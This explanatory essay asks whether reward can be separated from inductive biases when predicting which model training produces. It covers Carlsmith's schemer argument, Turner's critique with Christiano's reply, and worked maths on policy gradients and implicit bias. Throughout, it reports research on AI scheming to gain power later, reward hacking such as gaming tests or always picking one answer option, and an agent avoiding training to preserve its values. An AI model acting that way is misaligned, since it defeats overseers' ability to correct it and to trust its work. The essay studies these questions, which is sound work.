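# Whether reward can be separated from the other criteria by which training selects a model

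## The question and the terms it is asked in

Machine learning produces an AI system by adjusting a neural network until it scores well on some measure. Many different networks can reach the same score, so people who try to predict what a trained system will be like often divide the causes into two. One is reward, the score that training assigns to a model's behaviour. The other is everything else that makes training end at one model rather than another, such as a tendency towards simple solutions or ones close to the initial network. The usual names for the two causes come from *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Researchers disagree about whether the split makes sense. This matters for AI safety because two systems that behave alike in training can behave very differently once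 people rely on them.

A small experiment shows the kind of case at issue. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in a maze. The training procedure and the reward were the same for every agent. Only the random seed differed, which set each network's starting values and the mazes it trained on. Trained agents typically reached a goal in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. The researchers then replaced the yellow line with a green line and a yellow gem. Most agents still navigated competently, but many headed for the green line and others for the gem.

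Ramanauskas and Şimşek offer a mundane explanation. The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green with no blue. An agent that had learned to find the line using the green grid would treat a green line as the same object, while an agent that relied on the red grid would pursue the gem. (A later regression gave this idea fair support, though less than they expected.) Either grid is enough to find a yellow line, so the amount of reward does not explain why one agent relies on green and another on red.

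Some language models show something similar. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice maths questions in which the right answer was always option A. A model could earn reward by solving the problem or by picking A. On test questions with the answers shuffled, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right, roughly what guessing would give. Larger models from the same family mostly kept solving the problems. Some models worked out the correct number in their written reasoning but chose A anyway. A simple numeric check found this in 19% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers, while another language model acting as judge found it in 66%.

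The two strategies earn equal reward only for a model that solves every problem correctly. Picking A is always right, so a model that solves four problems in five would earn more by switching to it, and a weaker model would gain even more. Some of the difference between small and large models may therefore be an ordinary effect of reward, and it takes some care to establish that two strategies earn equal reward.

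### The basic terms

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, and a model is a network whose weights have particular values. Training changes the weights by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes many small changes, each in the direction that most improves the score on the current data. In reinforcement learning, the model acts or answers, and the score is a reward. In supervised learning, the training data already contain the right answers, and the score is a loss, a measure of error. Low loss corresponds to high reward, and Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely to cover both.

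A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. "Solve the problem and choose the matching letter" is one policy, and "choose A" is another. A perfect solver and a model that always picks A give the same answers on Mishra and colleagues' training questions, because the correct answer is always A. Their answers differ when the options are shuffled so that the correct answer is no longer A.

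Inductive bias is whatever, other than the data or reward, makes a learning process prefer one solution to another. The best-known illustration uses a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin always sat at the far right end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in training, and Langosco and colleagues argue that the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm mostly determine which one an agent learns. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often, because "go right" then sometimes missed the reward.

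In supervised learning, models with similar losses can also generalize differently. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small language models on statements about the geometry of a map of cities, changing only the random seed. The final losses all fell within a 5% band. They then trained each model further on a new task, measuring angles between cities within the same region, and tested it on angles involving cities from two regions. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Loss before the extra training correlated only weakly with accuracy, and picking the models with the lowest loss was no better than chance at finding the models that did well on this test.

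Finally, a model class is a group of possible models sorted by what drives their behaviour. Carlsmith's classes include reward-seekers, which pursue reward for its own sake; schemers, which perform well in training to gain power for some longer-term goal; and "training saints", which pursue exactly what training rewards. Models in any of these classes could earn high reward, so knowing that training rewards success isn't enough to predict which class it will produce.

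### Contributors to reward and extra criteria

Arguments about which class to expect often appeal to a model's simplicity, or to its speed, meaning how little computation it needs to reach an answer. Carlsmith distinguishes two ways such a property can matter. It may be a contributor to reward, which matters only because it helps a model get more reward, or an extra criterion, which training favours even when it does not affect reward.

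His example compares a schemer with a training saint. A schemer can do well in training with almost any long-term goal, so its goal can be very simple, meaning that the network needs few weights to store it. On the contributors-to-reward version of the argument, the schemer earns more reward because its simple goal frees up weights for other uses. On the extra-criteria version, the schemer and the saint earn the same reward, but training produces the schemer because training favours simplicity as well as reward.

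The two versions start from the same claim about goals and make the same prediction, but they depend on different assumptions. The contributors version holds only if weights are scarce, because a network with plenty to spare gains little from a shorter goal. The extra-criteria version depends on gradient descent actually favoring simplicity, and favoring the same kind of simplicity that the goal has. Carlsmith finds the contributors version the most compelling reason to think simplicity matters. He allows that there may be more to it, and points to work by Chris Mingard suggesting that networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before any training for reward. He had not looked into that work in depth.

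He also gives an example of what an extra criterion might look like. Sometimes a network reaches zero error on its training data but still does badly on new data, then improves on new data as training continues. Training has then produced at least two models with perfect scores on the training data, and the later one is better. One possible explanation is that the inductive biases needed more time to take effect.

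It is not always obvious whether training selects for a property through reward or through some other criterion. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, relies on a similar distinction and treats speed as a prior (a leaning that exists before behaviour is considered). A reader objected in a comment that slowness can only count against a model by reducing its reward. The reply agreed that this is true in some cases, such as when long answers are penalised. But a language model has a fixed number of layers, which caps how many steps of computation it can do in sequence before producing each piece of text, and gradient descent might also favour shorter computations for reasons unrelated to reward. So "speed" covers several effects, and not all of them act through reward.

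Whether simplicity only contributes to reward or is an extra criterion affects which model we should expect training to produce. If it only contributes to reward, we should expect the model that earns the most, give or take some noise and slack in training, and we needn't consider simplicity separately because its effect is already in the total. If it is an extra criterion, predicting the result also requires knowing which criteria training applies and how much each one counts. Training may then produce a model that earns somewhat less, if the inductive biases favour it enough. The distinction also matters in practice, because developers might be able to change the biases themselves.

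Carlsmith draws the distinction but says it may turn out not to be important. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, had suggested to him that two comparisons are views of the same question, at least with the right constants. One compares the rewards of models that the inductive biases favour equally, and the other compares how strongly the biases favour models with equal loss. As a rough parallel, a shopper can look for the best car under a given price or the cheapest car above a given quality, and with matching limits both searches can end at the same car.

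Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the choice of approach irrelevant. He imagines a house-buyer who searches very hard for the cheapest house but also has other, poorly understood preferences. To guess which house the buyer chose, he would look at the price. That seems right if prices vary. But if fifty houses share the lowest price, price only narrows the guess to those fifty, and choosing among them requires knowing the buyer's other preferences. Similarly, how well reward predicts which model training selects depends largely on how many different models tie, or nearly tie, for the highest reward.

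### The objection and the reply

The critics base their objection on how training works. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network through a series of local updates, each of which depends on the weights already there. On this view, ranking finished models by reward and then by other criteria ignores the process that produces them, in which reward and the other criteria do not act separately.

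The defenders answer that a second cause is needed because reward leaves too much undecided. Mallen and Shlegeris argue that reward-seekers, schemers and models driven by a patchwork of narrower motives could all be equally good at getting selected, so they add "implicit priors", a catch-all for influences other than selection by behaviour. They accept that their account would not help much if path dependence is strong, meaning that the final model depends heavily on details of the training process.

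A follow-up essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains why the defenders want to tell these motives apart. Two models could behave identically in training but cheat on coding tests for different reasons. One that cheats because it wants reward may look for inventive new ways to get it when they become available, while one that cheats out of a collection of narrow habits probably won't.

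### Three meanings of "coherent"

Part of the disagreement comes from the different things people might mean by calling the split coherent. They could mean that the two causes can be written as separate terms, that each can be changed while the other stays fixed, or that the split improves predictions. The split may be coherent in one of these senses but not in another.

Ideally, reward and the extra criteria would be separate terms in a formula that scores each model, and training would pick the model with the highest total. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy model that partly fits this ideal. In a mixture of fixed policies, training adjusts each policy's share by following the gradient of expected reward. The shares of policies that earn less than the maximum shrink towards zero. Among policies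 that tie for the maximum, whichever began with the larger share increases its lead. The roles of reward and the starting shares therefore seem cleanly divided, with reward eliminating the lower-earning policies and the starting shares determining the order of the rest.

The equations behind it separate reward from starting advantage less cleanly. Take two tied policies with shares w₁ and w₂, each earning reward r, in a mixture whose average reward is R. The logarithm of the ratio w₁/w₂ grows at the rate (w₁ − w₂) × (r − R), which multiplies the starting advantage by the reward. Suppose the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the policies earn 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.8 and the rate is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the third policy earned 0.5 instead, the average would be 0.9 and the rate would halve to 0.02. The losing policy's reward thus affects how quickly the two tied policies separate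 and, if training stops early, how far apart their shares end up.

Separating the effect of the rewards from that of the starting model requires an experiment that changes one and holds the other fixed. This is hard in ordinary reinforcement learning because a model generates its own answers, so a different starting model produces different answers and receives different rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers stored a set of answers, attached random rewards to them, and trained two versions of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers and rewards. The outcomes differed, which must be due to the starting model, since the rewards were identical.

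Even when the second half of the split can be isolated as a whole, its parts may not be separable. Yang and Park took ten of their models and recombined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A model's original score did not predict how well its starting weights would do with other data orders, or how well its data order would do with other starting weights. The good models did well because of their particular combinations of starting weights and data order.

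A split between reward and the other criteria need not be exact to predict well, and even an exact split is useless for prediction if nobody can measure one of its terms. Prediction can still be possible when the outcome depends strongly on training history. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to pursue one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and tested which objects they preferred when offered new pairs. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, and swapping the order of the stages could change the result considerably. Yet a model with only a few variables predicted the preferences well, including for types of training it had not been fitted to.

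That success does not straightforwardly help the defenders, because Brown and Young's method simulates training stage by stage, whereas Carlsmith's split compares finished models. Their method is an alternative to the split, at least in mazes. But a rougher method that needs only the finished models could still be useful for large language models, whose training is far harder to reduce to a few variables.

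## What reward does in a single training update

Turner's objection concerns how a reward affects a network's weights. For policy-gradient methods, a short formula describes this effect. These methods include PPO and GRPO, which developers commonly use to train language models. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting *Reward is not the optimization target* to methods of this kind, so the formula is a good way to test his objection.

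### From a reward to a change in the weights

Suppose a model gives each possible answer y with probability π(y), and that answer earns a reward r(y). The model's expected reward is the sum of π(y) × r(y) over all possible answers. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, gives for each weight how fast the quantity rises as that weight increases. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient of expected reward is the sum of r(y) × ∇π(y) over all possible answers.

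Nobody can add up every answer a language model might give. Calculus offers a way around this, because ∇π(y) equals π(y) × ∇log π(y). The gradient then becomes the sum of π(y) × r(y) × ∇log π(y), which is the average of r(y) × ∇log π(y) over answers drawn from the model itself, and a sample is enough to estimate an average. So the algorithm draws an answer from the model, scores it, and changes the weights by

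η × r(y) × ∇log π(y)

where η is the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each step.

Reward is a single number in this formula, and it can lengthen, shorten or reverse the step. Apart from its sign, the direction of the step comes from ∇log π(y), which has one component for each of the network's weights and depends only on the current network and the answer y. The network also determines which answers are available to reward, since y is sampled from its probabilities.

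But if every answer earns the same reward, the pushes cancel on average, because probabilities sum to one and can't all go up together. The update therefore depends on how much better an answer does than the alternatives. Most algorithms subtract some average from the reward and multiply the gradient by the remainder, called the advantage, so a reward of 1 has no effect on a model that always gets 1. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, cites work by Razin and colleagues showing that the gradient can vanish when rewards vary little.

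Reward also partly determines the direction of the update when an algorithm averages over several answers, as algorithms do in practice. If the gradient for one answer points north and the gradient for another points east, their rewards determine the direction of the combined step. That step is still a mixture of directions that come from the network.

The network's current probabilities affect how much a given reward achieves, too. Language models use a function called softmax to turn scores for the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) into probabilities. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) derives the effect of one update on the probability of the token the model has just produced. For an update that acts directly on the scores, the change is approximately

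η × A × p × [(1 − p)² + the sum of the squares of the other tokens' probabilities]

where A is the advantage and p is the token's current probability. Take two possible tokens and let η × A be 0.1. A token with a 50% probability gains about 2.5 percentage points. One at 1% gains about 0.2 points, and one at 99% gains only 0.002. The reward is the same in all three cases, but the largest effect is more than a thousand times the smallest.

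### How an update on one input changes the answers to others

People who argue about schemers and reward-seekers mostly care about behaviour in situations that training never covered. The update formula can be extended to these. Let f(x) be a network's output on input x, and suppose training takes one step on x. The step changes the weights by η × error × ∇f(x), where the error is the target minus the output. A small change in the weights changes the output on some other input x′ by the dot product of that change with ∇f(x′), meaning that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Putting these together gives

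change in f(x′) ≈ η × error × [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)].

Researchers call the part in square brackets the tangent kernel. It is large when the model's outputs on the two inputs depend on the same weights in the same way, so that correcting one also changes the other, and zero when they depend on different weights. The formula leaves out terms that shrink with the square of the step size, which is reasonable when steps are small. Ren (2025) bases the thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* on a version of the formula for classifiers. In an analogy with physics, Ren describes the error as a force and the kernel as shaping that force's effect on each of the other examples.

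The kernel is computed from the current weights. It stays fixed throughout training in an infinitely wide network, but in ordinary networks it changes as the weights change.

For reinforcement learning on language models, Tomihari derives a similar formula in which the reward multiplies the kernel and a term for the sampled token. Part of the kernel measures how similar the network's internal representations of two texts are. These representations are fairly similar even for unrelated texts. The average similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. As long as similarities are never negative, this part of the update raises the sampled token more than any other token, whatever the context. Rewarding an answer that contains "therefore" would then raise "therefore" in texts unrelated to the question. Tomihari uses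 this to explain why models become more confident and less varied under reinforcement learning, as they did in the experiments. The rest of the kernel distinguishes contexts better.

Whether a reward for solving one problem helps with the next depends on how the network represents the two problems. *TraPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for reasoning, assumes that correct answers to different questions have gradients pointing in similar directions. That is plausible if the model is solving the problems. But when Mishra and colleagues trained models on questions whose answer was always A, the gradients for all the correct answers shared another direction, the one that makes A more likely.

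### Two networks that behave identically and learn differently

A network with only four weights shows how much the kernel can matter. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

f(x₁, x₂) = u₁ × v₁ × x₁ + u₂ × v₂ × x₂.

Let u₁ = v₁ = 1, u₂ = 4 and v₂ = 0.25. The products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ both equal 1, so the network adds its two inputs. A second network with the pairs swapped, so that 4 and 0.25 multiply x₁, also adds its two inputs. The two networks produce the same output for every input, so any reward for behaviour would be the same for both.

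Suppose we train both networks for one step on the input (1, 1), with a target of 3 and a learning rate of 0.01. Both output 2, so the error is 1. The gradient for each weight is the other weight in its pair times the input. In the original network, u₁ and v₁ each rise by 0.01, while u₂ rises by 0.0025 and v₂ by 0.04. The product u₁ × v₁ goes from 1 to about 1.02, and u₂ × v₂ goes from 1 to about 1.16. For small steps, the coefficient on x₁ changes by the learning rate times the error times u₁² + v₁², which is 2. For x₂, the last factor is 4² + 0.25² = 16.06, so its coefficient changes about eight times as much. In the swapped network, the coefficient on x₁ changes about eight times as much as the one on x₂.

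| Input | Both networks before the step | Original network after | Swapped network after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2.18 | 2.18 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.02 | 1.16 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.16 | 1.02 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −0.14 | 0.14 |

After the step, the networks still give the same output on the training input, so they would continue to receive the same reward. Their outputs now differ on the other inputs in the table, and on (1, −1) they differ in sign. More training on the same example doesn't fix this. If it continues in very small steps until the output on (1, 1) is exactly 3, where the error is zero, the original network computes about 1.12x₁ + 1.88x₂, and the swapped one about 1.88x₁ + 1.12x₂.

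The effect also occurs outside toy networks, in networks built from ReLU units, a standard component. Multiplying all the weights leading into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights leading out of it by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that two networks related in this way can compute very different functions after a single gradient step. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that this happens partly because the rescaling changes how fast the incoming weights change direction relative to the outgoing ones.

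*Path-SGD* also proposes a training rule that such rescaling does not affect. Under this rule, the two four-weight networks would continue to behave identically, with the data, target and error unchanged. This supports the split, because it shows that something other than reward, here the update rule acting on the stored weights, can determine how a model generalises. But it also raises a problem for the split's defenders, because the two networks compute the same function before the step. A criterion that ranks models by what they compute, such as the simplicity of their behaviour, would have to rank both equally, and so could not predict that they will diverge.

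### Turner's case against "training selects for"

Turner's essay defines a "reward optimizer" narrowly, as an agent that reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. In the essay and in long exchanges in the comments, Turner rejected the inference, which many people had made, that we should expect such agents because reinforcement learning selects for agents that get reward. Turner also argued that "training selects for X" is a poor guide to what training produces.

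Part of the case is that, under the update formula, an algorithm can't learn from an answer the model never gives. Turner imagines that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, could trigger a glitch worth a million points by performing 300 precise actions in a row. If the agent had a one in ten chance of getting each action right, it would complete the sequence once in 10³⁰⁰ attempts on average, and until it did, the million points would have no effect on its weights. Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms find the best policy, but only under conditions that real training doesn't meet. Value iteration, for example, estimates the value of every possible state and passes high values back from each state to its neighbours, including states the agent has never visited. In Turner's example, value iteration would eventually send the agent to get a very rewarding drug on the other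 side of the world, while an agent that learns only from what it has tried might never be drawn to it.

Another part concerns what counts as X. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Turner adds a deliberately odd criterion that also fits all the feedback so far. It matches human approval until next year but assigns enormous approval in unfamiliar situations that involve making cheese. The natural reply is that this criterion is more complicated to learn. Turner calls the reply reasonable but points out that it relies on how training works, and people often use selection arguments to avoid having to know that.

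An agent that understands its own training might also influence which data it learns from. Turner describes an agent that has only been rewarded for reaching raspberries, at 1 point each. It then encounters a maze with a blueberry worth 100 points. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries and that it would then reach fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze and is never updated on the larger reward.

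Finally, Turner compares this style of argument to the reasoning of a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but little about animals. Wolves with sniper rifles would have a huge advantage over other wolves, so the gunsmith concludes that wolves will evolve sniper rifles. The advantage would be real, but no series of small mutations leads from paws to rifles, and the gunsmith would need to know some biology to see that.

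Turner allows selection arguments in one situation, when the candidates visibly differ in a trait and selection acts on that trait. The argument then doesn't need to explain the mechanism, because the variation shows that one exists. For example, someone hiring a dog-sitter can't observe what the candidates will do alone in the house, but can reject one who steals during the interview. People who steal in front of their host probably also steal in private, so this selects a little for honesty in private too. Gradient descent, however, usually works on one network at a time, and it can't act on differences that never appear in training.

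### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the use of human feedback to train language models, replied in the comments. He wrote that if model A has a lower loss than model B, that is a strong initial reason to expect gradient descent to learn A, though complications about how gradient descent searches might outweigh it. He granted that this isn't a theorem and that gradient descent won't find the very best policy. But he still expected that once a system understands the world well, it will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and that gradient descent will therefore tend to move towards choosing actions that way.

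He also thought that the emphasis on local changes seemed to rule out learning that does happen. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, began training with no grasp of what words mean. If training could only strengthen the thinking already there, it is hard to see how the model could have moved beyond statistical associations between words.

Turner answered that a lower loss gives a reason to expect an outcome but doesn't explain what would cause it, and that supervised learning differs because it supplies the exact direction towards the right output. To illustrate how something new gets started, Turner described an agent that earns reward for leaving a maze by turning right. An update on many mazes at once will favour whatever makes the agent turn right when the exit is on the right and not when a wall is there, so the agent has to develop some way of telling exits from walls. Nothing similar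 forces it to represent the memory location that holds the reward.

Suppose one of the pairs in the four-weight network has u = 1 and v = 0. The pair contributes nothing to the output, but the gradient for v is u times the input, so the next update starts to use the pair. Gradient descent can thus strengthen something that played no part in earning the reward. (In November 2022, Turner corrected the essay's related claim that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, having decided that this was not true in general.) If u and v are both 0, both gradients are 0, and gradient descent will never use the pair, however much reward it could bring in. New abilities can therefore develop from half-finished parts, which is enough to answer the worry about GPT-3, but they can't develop where the gradient is exactly zero, as in the case of the wolves.

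A similar calculation shows what each side gets right about the blueberry. Take a simple agent that doesn't plan and has only two options, the raspberry for 1 point and the blueberry for 100. Let p be its probability of going for the blueberry. With a softmax policy that acts directly on scores, the average push on the blueberry's score is

η × p × (1 − p) × (100 − 1).

This is always positive, so training always pushes towards the larger reward, as Christiano's argument would suggest. But the strength of the push depends on how often the agent already tries the blueberry. At p = 0.5 it is about 25 times η. If the agent tries the blueberry once in a million attempts, the push is about 0.0001 times η, or 250,000 times weaker. Whether training reaches the larger reward in practice depends on how long it runs and how rare the behaviour is at the start. In a real network, updates from other tasks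 would also shift p through the kernel, in either direction.

Another commenter objected to the raspberry agent itself. Turner's agent can predict that the blueberry would cause a large update to its values, but the commenter argued that this amounts to predicting a high reward, so a sensible planner would take the blueberry. The commenter's example was EfficientZero, a game-playing algorithm that plans with a learned model of the game. EfficientZero should take the blueberry, and it would never learn anything if it avoided everything it predicted would cause a large update.

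A third participant defended Turner, arguing that planning systems usually rely on a learned sense of which situations are good, and that this sense can differ from reward. For example, some people avoid addictive drugs because they foresee what the drugs would do to them. The commenter replied that the possibility of a mismatch doesn't establish how often it occurs.

This is hard to settle in general because the two sides are imagining different agents. An agent that ranks its plans by predicted reward takes the blueberry. One that ranks them by how many raspberries they lead to does not, and the raspberry story shows that such an agent, if training ever produced one, could keep itself from changing.

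### Later statements

In 2025 Turner returned to the essay because language models had become known for "reward hacking", such as writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Turner argued that this is different from optimizing for reward. A model that hard-codes the answers to a test has found an unintended way to satisfy the task's specification, whereas a reward optimizer would seek the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence, Turner cited an Anthropic experiment that gradually nudged the company's model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function, which Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. In a comment on OpenAI's work on reward hacking, posted under the username TurnTrout, Turner objected to an analogy with people who are after money, because they want money from the start, whereas a model doesn't start out wanting reward and is only updated by it.

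Some readers doubted that the distinction matters much. One argued that a model determined to pass the tests at any cost is dangerous for similar reasons to a pure reward optimizer. Another wasn't sure which of the two descriptions applied to a model that overwrote the timer when told to make a program run fast.

Turner also withdrew an argument from the 2022 essay, that thoughts about reward would come too late in training to become a central motive because an agent would pick up other motives before it learned that reward exists. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than in 2022, but still doesn't expect ordinary reinforcement learning to produce one spontaneously. This change fits the formula well, since Turner revised only a view of what the starting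 network already contains, not of reward itself.

### What the critique rules out

Turner's arguments are a strong reason to doubt that training ends at the policy with the highest possible reward. A policy-gradient method updates the model using the rewards of answers it actually gives, and how fast the model learns from an answer depends on how often it gives that answer. To predict that a model will exploit some opportunity for reward, we need a reason to think the model will find it during training.

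These examples do much less to undermine the distinction between reward and other criteria. The red object example is close to the defenders' own reason for adding a second cause. The hidden glitch example narrows the candidates to models that training can reach, and a defender could count ease of reach as another criterion. That would be a large concession, because how easily training can reach a model depends on where training starts and what happens along the way. Nobody could assess this criterion from the finished model alone, as they might hope to do with simplicity or speed.

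The formula creates a further difficulty because it multiplies reward by something that comes from the network, much as in the mixture of fixed policies. In a single update, a researcher can still separate the effects of reward and network by holding the network and its answer fixed, changing the reward, and seeing whether the step grows, shrinks or reverses. From the next update onwards this no longer works, because the earlier reward has already altered the network. The size of the first step therefore affects how unevenly the next one is spread across the coefficients. If the first step in the four-weight example had been ten times as large, the factors that govern how fast the two coefficients move would have gone from 2 and 16.06 to 2.42 and 16.62. The coefficient on x₂ would then move about 6.9 times as far as the one on x₁, instead of 8 times.

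### Whether gradient descent is a form of natural selection

Both the gunsmith's wolves and the phrase "training selects for" compare training to evolution. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, shows that one equation can describe both:

change = M × f + b + ξ.

Here f is a force towards better performance, M is a table of numbers that rescales the force in each direction, b covers other systematic influences such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Frank presents this as a way of sorting change into parts, not as an empirical hypothesis. In natural selection, M records how traits vary in the population. If no wolf is even slightly closer to having a rifle than any other, the entry for rifles is zero, and no advantage can produce a change in that direction. In plain gradient descent, M rescales the force on every weight equally.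 But if we describe the four-weight network by its two coefficients instead of its weights, the factors 2 and 16.06 serve as M, while the force on each coefficient is the same. In this description, reward and the network contribute separate factors to each step.

*Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) argues that the two methods share more than a form. It analyses a procedure that adds a small random number to every weight of a network and then decides whether to keep the result. The procedure always keeps a mutation that doesn't raise the loss, and the more a mutation raises the loss, the less likely the procedure is to keep it. As the mutations shrink toward zero, the network's average path approaches that of gradient descent. In a test on a network with 90 weights learning a sine curve, the average of 1,000 runs with small but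 finite mutations illustrated the match.

Individual steps are much noisier than the average suggests. If the mutations have a typical size of σ, the drift down the slope is proportional to σ², while the random movement is proportional to σ. In a typical case with σ = 0.01 and a slope of 1, each step moves a weight about 0.00005 in the useful direction and about 0.01 at random, so the accumulated useful movement takes about 40,000 steps to match the random movement. The process also involves only one network and its latest mutant, rather than a population.

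A forum post gave a similar proof for a simplified model of natural selection, with a fixed measure of fitness and no mixing of genes, and called the result an equivalence with stochastic gradient descent. A critic objected that the two processes have different kinds of noise. The randomness in stochastic gradient descent comes from which training examples are in the batch. Suppose two weights have an average gradient of zero, but every example pushes both up or both down. Stochastic gradient descent will always move the two together, while random mutations will move them independently. The critic added that unless mutations are extremely small, selection also responds to the curvature of the loss, which a gradient step does not.

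The post's author conceded that the proof didn't show the noise was the same, but considered this a minor detail and suggested that a richer model with varying environments could reproduce the correlations. The critic replied that one can't call a detail minor without knowing what conclusion the comparison is meant to support.

Although plain stochastic gradient descent and the mutation procedure reduce the loss in the same way on average, the noise strongly affects which model training selects among those with equal reward. Once a network has zero error on every training example, gradient descent stops, because the error multiplies the whole gradient step. The mutation procedure still accepts every change that leaves the loss the same, so the network keeps moving at random among the models that tie.

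## When the extra criterion can be written as a function, and when it cannot

For some simple models, we can work out in advance where gradient descent will stop. Out of all the models with perfect loss, it picks the one with the lowest value of a formula that doesn't depend on the data, called a regularisation function. This fits the view that reward can be separated from the other criteria. For other models, including one with only three weights, researchers have proved that no useful formula of this kind exists.

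### Linear regression

Take a model with two weights that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. The pairs of weights that fit this example exactly form the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the error times that weight's input, so every step moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) or the opposite direction. Training that starts at (0, 0) therefore ends at (1, 2), and training that starts at (3, 0) ends at (3.4, 0.8).

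The direction (1, 2) is perpendicular to the line of perfect models, so in both cases training ends at the perfect model nearest its start. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that this holds for any number of weights and examples, as long as the loss reaches zero. Every step is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never moves perpendicular to all of them, which would leave the model's training answers unchanged. Changing the step size or training on random batches doesn't affect where training ends, and neither does adding momentum if the weights start at zero.

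Here the split holds exactly. The data determine the line, and training ends at the point on it closest to the starting weights. If the target changes from 5 to 10, the line moves but the formula stays the same, and training from (0, 0) ends at (2, 4). The formula depends on the starting weights, but anyone who knows them can calculate the final weights without running the training.

A developer could get the same result by adding a penalty for large weights. Suppose training minimises half the squared error plus ½λ(w₁² + w₂²), where λ sets the penalty's strength. The best weights are then (1, 2) multiplied by 5/(5 + λ). With λ = 1 that is about (0.83, 1.67), which doesn't quite fit the example, and with λ = 0.01 it is about (0.998, 1.996). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that as λ shrinks to zero, the penalised solution always approaches the one that gradient descent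 reaches from zero. Gradient descent thus behaves as if the objective contained a tiny penalty.

### Other ways to measure distance

Mirror descent is a family of training methods that apply the usual update to a transformed version of the weights. A function ψ defines the transformation, and each step changes ∇ψ(w) instead of w. Gunasekar and colleagues prove that mirror descent, if it reaches zero loss, ends at the perfect model w with the smallest value of

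D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀) · (w − w₀)

where w₀ is the start. D is called the Bregman divergence, and it measures how far ψ at w lies above a straight-line extrapolation from w₀. If ψ is half the squared length of w, then D is half the squared distance and the method is ordinary gradient descent.

If ψ is instead the sum of w log w − w over all the weights, each step adds to the logarithms of the weights, which multiplies the weights themselves. With both weights starting at 0.01 and the same training example as before, ordinary gradient descent ends at about (1.00, 2.00), while the logarithmic version ends at about (0.16, 2.42). The second input is twice the first, so the logarithm of w₂ rises twice as fast. When w₁ has grown by a factor of about 15.6, w₂ has grown by the square of that factor, about 242.

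This matters for neural networks because ordinary gradient descent on a network's weights can amount to mirror descent on the function it computes. Zhao works through a model whose coefficients are the squares of its weights. A small coefficient comes from a small weight, and the gradient includes that weight as a factor, so small coefficients change slowly. With very small steps, the coefficients follow the same path as under the logarithmic version of mirror descent. The four-weight network from the previous section behaves the same way if the two weights in each pair start equal, because they then stay equal.

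Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse a version in which each coefficient β is the difference between two squared weights. All the weights start at the same value α, so every coefficient starts at zero whatever α is. Networks with different values of α therefore compute the same function at the start, but training takes them to different places. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, with infinitely small steps, training that reaches zero loss ends at the perfect model with the smallest value of

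Q(β) = α² × the sum of q(β/α²) over the coefficients, where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2).

When z is small, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α favours a small sum of squares. When z is large, q(z) grows roughly like |z| log |z|, and as α shrinks the criterion approaches the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Applied to the example with input (1, 2) and target 5, the formula gives these results:

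| Starting size α of every weight | Final coefficient on x₁ | Final coefficient on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |
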